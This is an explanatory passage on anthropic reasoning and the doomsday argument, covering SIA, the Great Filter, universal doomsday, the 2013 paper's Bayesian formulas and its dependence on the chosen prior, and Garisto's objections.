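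Ordinary evidence still counts, because Lacki divides each theory into detailed versions that specify who observes what. If an urn holds either one ball or ten, the ten-ball theory has ten versions, one for each ball you might draw. Drawing ball 1 rules out nine of them, so the probability that the urn holds one ball is 10/11, the usual answer.

Lacki's method is unfinished. He has to make the detailed versions of a theory share one estimate of where you are, because otherwise you would always conclude that you are whichever observer fits the data. He concedes that he has no entirely clear reason for this except that it gives the right answers. In some cases, the method also favours larger populations whatever you observe.

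Lacki's point about who can be born when is more damaging to Gerig. Lacki examines a model with the same existence formula as Gerig's, in which any possible person can be born at any rank. The doomsday effect cancels with one world and can return with a vast number of them, but only if there are as many worlds in which you, with all your memories, are the first human as worlds in which you live in 2021. Lacki considers this physically improbable, because history shapes people. If someone like you can be born only at about your rank, the people of the far future are like the monkeys in Gerig's variant, and you can't infer anything from your rank about what comes later.

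Gerig could reply that your instances need not share your memories, since he thinks he might have been a jovian. But then a possible person must be something that could exist in any century, and he doesn't say what that is. This is a more serious problem than solipsism, because the calculation cannot give 0.99999 without specifying what a possible person is.

### A gloomy forecast from SIA

Unlimited SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument, but Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, uses it in a different argument that also leads to a gloomy forecast. She starts by noting that space near us seems dead. If life often arose and spread between the stars, we would expect to see signs of it, so some obstacle, called the Great Filter, must almost always stop dead matter from becoming a lasting, expanding civilization. The question is whether most of this filter is behind us or ahead of us.

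Suppose that only one in a billion suitable planets ever produces an expanding civilization. If the hard step comes early, perhaps at the origin of life, one planet in the billion might reach our stage and go on to expand. If it comes late, a million might reach our stage and all but one fail to expand. The late filter gives a million times as many people in our position, so SIA favours it by a million to one. The usual cancellation doesn't remove this factor, because the two theories differ in how many civilizations reach our stage, not only in what happens to them afterwards.

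Grace's argument needs no ceiling and no random pick among instances. It also works in universes far too small for Gerig's argument, where his rule gives the same results as SIA. Someone who accepts his rule would therefore have reason for pessimism there too, provided the silence of space is evidence of a filter. According to *Katja Grace*, a short biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, her longer work on the subject concludes that SIA, SSA and Neal's rule all imply that the future steps of the filter are larger than we would otherwise think.

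Neal's own calculation is much less gloomy. He models the chance that other species would have prevented your existence or made themselves known to you, and accounts for the fact that none has done either. In one set of examples, he considers a single factor that helps determine whether a species spreads or makes contact, such as its chance of avoiding self-destruction. The average estimate for this factor falls from 0.111 to between 0.089 and 0.097, depending on how much opportunity other species had to interfere.

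*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* accepts that SIA gives overwhelming reason to reject very large early filters, but not that we are therefore doomed. A civilization that survived and spread could simulate enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. SIA would then favour the theory that we are among them, and that theory requires at least one civilization to have got past the filter.

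## The 2013 paper on universal doomsday

In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin had already distinguished the fate of civilizations in general from the fate of our own. They coined the term "universal doomsday" for the conclusion that long-lived civilizations are rare everywhere. Gerig agreed with the conclusion but criticized their derivation. In 2013 he, Olum and Vilenkin published a paper in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics*, with a different derivation and a much milder forecast than the one in Gerig's preprint.

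### Universal and particular dooms

Knobe, a philosopher, and his two physicist co-authors start from inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast just before the hot early universe. In practically all versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere, and space is infinite. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of distinct histories in any finite region, so every possible history happens infinitely often. Infinitely many civilizations like ours therefore die early, and infinitely many others spread across their galaxies.

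The 2013 paper compares infinite numbers of civilizations by first considering those inside a large sphere. The long-lived fraction, f_L, is the value that the share of long-lived civilizations in the sphere approaches as the sphere grows.

If you knew f_L, you would learn nothing more about our future from your birth rank, just as you learn nothing from a low room number in Olum's repeated coin toss. The chance that our civilization is long-lived would be f_L.

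Nobody knows f_L, the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, but our birth rank is evidence about it. Unless long-lived civilizations are extremely rare, nearly everyone is born late in one of them. We were not, so we should lower our estimate of f_L, and with it our estimate of the chance that our own civilization will be long-lived.

Knobe and colleagues use asteroids to draw a practical distinction from this. An asteroid heading for Earth is a particular doom. Its orbit doesn't affect what happens in other solar systems, so a low birth rank gives us no reason to think such an orbit more likely. But the process that forms solar systems may produce similar numbers of asteroids everywhere. If those numbers are high, civilizations everywhere die sooner, which is a universal doom. We should therefore worry more about a large undetected population of asteroids than about the path of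 any one of them. Similarly, the possibility that explosions of nearby stars are deadlier than we believe should worry us more than the possibility that a particular one will explode.

### Why we do not live in a galactic civilization

Olum had also stated the problem as a puzzle in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), asking why we do not belong to a civilization that fills its galaxy. A galaxy like ours has about 10¹¹ stars, of which perhaps 1% have planets fit to colonize. With 10¹⁰ people on each planet, a galactic civilization would have 10¹⁹ members, a billion times as many as ours. Even if 90% of existing civilizations are small, only about one observer in a hundred million belongs to a small one.

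Olum considers ten possible solutions and finds none of them very attractive. One is to treat our civilization as typical, instead of treating ourselves as typical individuals. Olum replies that anyone placed in one of many groups, half with 10 people and half with 1,000, should expect to be in a large one, even if the members of each group discuss the question together. Another is to say that people in galactic civilizations no longer wonder about such things and so don't count. But by the same reasoning, physicists who have not found a particle could learn nothing from their failure, since civilizations that had found it would no longer be looking.

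Olum thinks universal doomsday is an incomplete solution to the puzzle, because it implies that almost no civilizations grow large but doesn't explain what stops them. He finds it hard to believe that a single danger destroys all but one in a billion. His best explanation is a series of obstacles, such as nuclear war, nanotechnology and a lack of interest in colonizing. Nine obstacles that each stop 90% of the civilizations that reach them would leave one in a billion.

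In *Too Early?*, Ćirković replies that few civilizations have become large so far. The early universe had fewer of the heavy elements that form planets, and more gamma-ray bursts, which can sterilize much of a galaxy. In his simple model, the chance that a small civilization has become large by time t is p × (1 − e^(−t/τ)), where p is the eventual chance and τ measures how long the universe stays hostile.

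With Olum's numbers, this needs an implausible value of τ. If p is 0.1, the term in brackets must be about 10⁻⁸ for small civilizations to contain even half of all observers. That makes τ about a hundred million times the present age of the galaxy. Ćirković also suggests a version with several critical steps, which does better. Eight steps, each with a one in ten chance of being complete by now, would give the required 10⁻⁸, but this is very similar to Olum's series of obstacles. The reply also works only if we compare ourselves with observers alive now, whereas the doomsday argument counts future observers too.

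### Gerig's criticism of the 2006 formula

Let n_S and n_L be the numbers of people in short-lived and long-lived civilizations, and let R be the size ratio, n_L/n_S. Knobe and colleagues write f_S for the frequency of short-lived civilizations, and they update their best estimate of it with Bayes' rule:

new f_S = (f_S/n_S) / (f_S/n_S + f_L/n_L)

Since n_L is far larger than n_S, the new f_S is close to 1 unless the old one was tiny.

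Gerig objects that "short-lived" changes meaning within the formula. In the prior, f_S is the chance that a randomly chosen civilization is short-lived, but 1/n_S is the chance of your birth rank if *our* civilization is short-lived. The two meanings differ because most people do not live in a typical civilization when some civilizations are far bigger than others.

Either way of making the formula consistent removes the update. If "short-lived" always refers to our own civilization, the prior must account for long-lived civilizations having more people, and the factors cancel. If it refers to a randomly chosen civilization, our birth rank is no evidence about that civilization once we have fixed the frequency. For example, suppose you know that exactly half of all civilizations are short-lived, and that R is 100,000. The 2006 formula would raise that fraction from 0.5 to 0.99999, although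 learning your birth rank can't change a frequency you already know.

Gerig's remedy is to update the probabilities of theories about the frequency, as in his calculation with four theories. "Short-lived" then has the same meaning throughout, and the fair coin is no longer a problem, because someone who is certain of the frequency has only one theory to consider.

Gerig thanked Olum for comments on the preprint, and the 2013 paper cites it among earlier treatments of the doomsday argument. The joint paper also uses Gerig's remedy, but allows f_L to take any value between 0 and 1.

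### The chance that our civilization is long-lived

The 2013 model keeps the two sizes of civilization. The evidence, D, is that we are among the first n_S people in ours. The average civilization has (1 − f_L)n_S + f_L n_L members, and n_S of them satisfy D whether it is short-lived or long-lived. For a randomly chosen observer, therefore:

P(D | f_L) = n_S / [(1 − f_L)n_S + f_L n_L] = 1 / [1 + f_L(R − 1)]

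This is 1 if no civilization is long-lived and 1/R if they all are.

For any given f_L, the chance that we are in a long-lived civilization, L, is f_L itself, as Knobe and colleagues had shown. We therefore need the average of f_L after taking D into account. Writing P(f_L) for the prior and integrating from 0 to 1:

P(L | D) = ∫ f_L P(f_L) / [1 + f_L(R − 1)] df_L ÷ ∫ P(f_L) / [1 + f_L(R − 1)] df_L

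Suppose every value of f_L is equally likely at first, so that P(f_L) = 1. The second integral is then ln R / (R − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the first is [1 − ln R / (R − 1)] / (R − 1). Dividing gives:

P(L | D) = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

If R is a million, the result is about 7%. The traditional doomsday argument, starting from even odds, gives about one in a million.

The forecast is milder because the uniform prior includes every frequency between the extremes. Before we consider our birth rank, there is a 90% chance that more than a tenth of civilizations are long-lived. Afterwards, that chance is about one in six. There is another one in six chance that the fraction is between a hundredth and a tenth, and roughly the same chance for each further factor of ten down to about a millionth. Most of the 7% comes from the top of this range. The median is much lower, at about one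 long-lived civilization in a thousand. Making R ten times larger adds one factor of ten to the range, so the forecast worsens only with the logarithm of R.

Gerig's calculation with four theories gave a more pessimistic answer because it allowed only the two extreme frequencies. If we give f_L = 0 and f_L = 1 a probability of 1/2 each, the same formula gives 1/(R + 1). With R = 100,000, as in his example, the chance of a long-lived civilization is 0.00001, which matches his result. With a uniform prior and the same R, it is about 8.7%. To check his result, Gerig added a theory in which half of all civilizations die early. This made little difference because it still left out the small but non-zero values of f_L, which fit our evidence far better than one half does.

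### How far the answer depends on the prior

The authors call the uniform prior a reasonable reflection of our ignorance, but it is less neutral than it looks, because it makes you 99.9999% sure at the start that more than one civilization in a million is long-lived. If you instead give a 1% probability to the theory that practically no civilizations are long-lived, and spread the other 99% evenly, then with R at a million, our birth rank raises that 1% to about 99.9%. The chance that our civilization is long-lived is then about 0.01%, compared with 7% under the uniform prior.

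By contrast, *How to Select Observers* shows that birth rank matters very little under a narrow prior, when you are already nearly sure what fraction of civilizations are long-lived. Someone certain that the fraction is between 40% and 60%, with no preference within that range, would lower their estimate of the chance that ours is long-lived only from 50% to about 49%.

The 2013 paper tries several other priors. One assumes that a civilization must survive k independent threats, and treats the fraction that survives each threat as equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The long-lived fraction is the product of these k fractions. When ln R is much larger than k, the chance that ours is long-lived is about k!/(ln R)^k:

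| Size ratio (R) | Traditional argument | One threat | Two threats | Three threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | 8.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 10⁶ | 1 in a million | 7.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10⁹ | 1 in a billion | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.07% |

The average prior chance of surviving halves with each extra threat, from 50% for one threat to 12.5% for three, which explains part of the fall from left to right regardless of birth rank. Still, the 2013 paper's summary that the chance is "about a few percent" if there are not too many threats fits only one threat, or two at most.

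They also consider priors in which a civilization survives each threat with a fixed probability q and the number of threats is uncertain. With q = 1/2 and R equal to a billion, our chance of survival is about 2% if the probability of each number of threats follows the falling half of a bell curve with a width of 5. If the probability instead falls exponentially, with each number of threats s = 3/4 times as likely as the one before, our chance is only about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

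Before we take our birth rank into account, both priors expect about three threats and give our civilization a roughly 40% chance of survival. (The preprint gives these chances as 0.8 and 0.81, but its own formulas give about 0.4 and 0.41.) The difference comes from the rare cases with 30 or more threats, in which fewer than one civilization in a billion survives. The bell curve gives these cases almost no probability, while the exponential prior gives them nearly 1 in 5,000. Under the exponential prior, taking our birth rank into account then raises their probability so much that they dominate the result. Nobody could choose between the two priors by studying actual threats, because they differ in how quickly the probability of an absurdly dangerous universe falls. The milder forecast of 7% is therefore much less secure than it looks.

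The authors do not call their results optimistic. They recommend spending heavily on ways to avert known threats and on colonizing space, to improve our chance of being among the few civilizations that survive.

### The disagreement over SIA

The three authors disagreed about SIA, which Olum had defended in earlier work, and they set it aside for the paper. They note that accepting it cancels the effect, as it does in the ordinary doomsday argument. Under SIA, with a uniform prior and the same number of civilizations in every theory, our chance of a long future stays at 50%.

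Gerig's own rule does not cancel the 2013 result, because in an infinite universe you would exist whatever the value of f_L. He could therefore treat existence as evidence, as Olum does, and still accept that result.

Simpson (2016) argues in *Apocalypse Now?* that a many-civilization doomsday effect holds even under unlimited SIA. He imagines pouring the balls from many urns into one and drawing a ball with a low number. As in the 2013 paper, he divides the probability of each theory by the average number of balls per urn. He then treats the total number of balls as a separate unknown, so SIA raises the probability of a large total without favouring large urns. He estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year.

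This works only if the total number of observers does not depend on the size of civilizations, in which case smaller civilizations must be more numerous. If instead the number of civilizations does not depend on their size, larger civilizations mean more observers, and SIA cancels the effect as before. The second assumption seems more natural, because how often intelligent life arises should not depend on how long it lasts. Simpson has therefore not shown that someone who accepts SIA should expect doom.

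### Are there really two doomsday arguments?

In *How to Select Observers*, Robert Garisto objects to the claim that universal doomsday can hold when ordinary doomsday fails. He argues that if we learn nothing about our own world from our birth rank, we cannot learn anything about other worlds from it. He also proves that the average fraction of short-lived worlds, after we take our birth rank into account, equals the probability that ours is short-lived.

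He is right about this, but the 2013 paper is consistent with his point. Its 7% is both the average fraction of civilizations that are long-lived and the chance that ours is. The objection applies better to the 2006 paper, which describes rejecting the particular doomsday argument and keeping only the universal one. Even that paper includes the claim that we should apply what we learn about civilizations to ourselves.

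The more important disagreement is over whether there is any effect. Garisto distinguishes inclusive selection, in which all the possibilities we consider are real somewhere, from exclusive selection, in which only some are. Imagine two prisons with the same number of cellblocks, one with only small blocks and the other with only large ones. If both prisons exist, a prisoner with a low cell number learns nothing about which one he is in, because each has equally many low-numbered cells. If only one prison exists and he does not know which, Garisto says the low number makes small blocks more likely.

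For the exclusive case, Garisto's formula is the same as the one in the 2013 paper. He writes y for the short-lived fraction and ρ for the size ratio, and divides the prior probability of each y by y + (1 − y)ρ. Since y is 1 − f_L and ρ is R, this is 1 + f_L(R − 1) again. With a uniform prior, he gets odds for a long-lived world over a short-lived one of:

[1 − (ln ρ + 1)/ρ] / [ln ρ − 1 + 1/ρ]

For a size ratio of a million, the odds are about 0.078 to 1, or a probability of about 7%. The two papers therefore differ only on whether the rival frequencies are mutually exclusive.

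The possible frequencies seem to be mutually exclusive. Different regions may have different shares of long-lived civilizations, but the universe as a whole has only one overall frequency, and that frequency is what we are unsure about. To make the selection inclusive, we would have to suppose that a universe exists for every frequency we consider possible, or count the people in merely possible universes as if they existed. Knobe and colleagues had already pointed out that counting possible people in this way amounts to accepting SIA.
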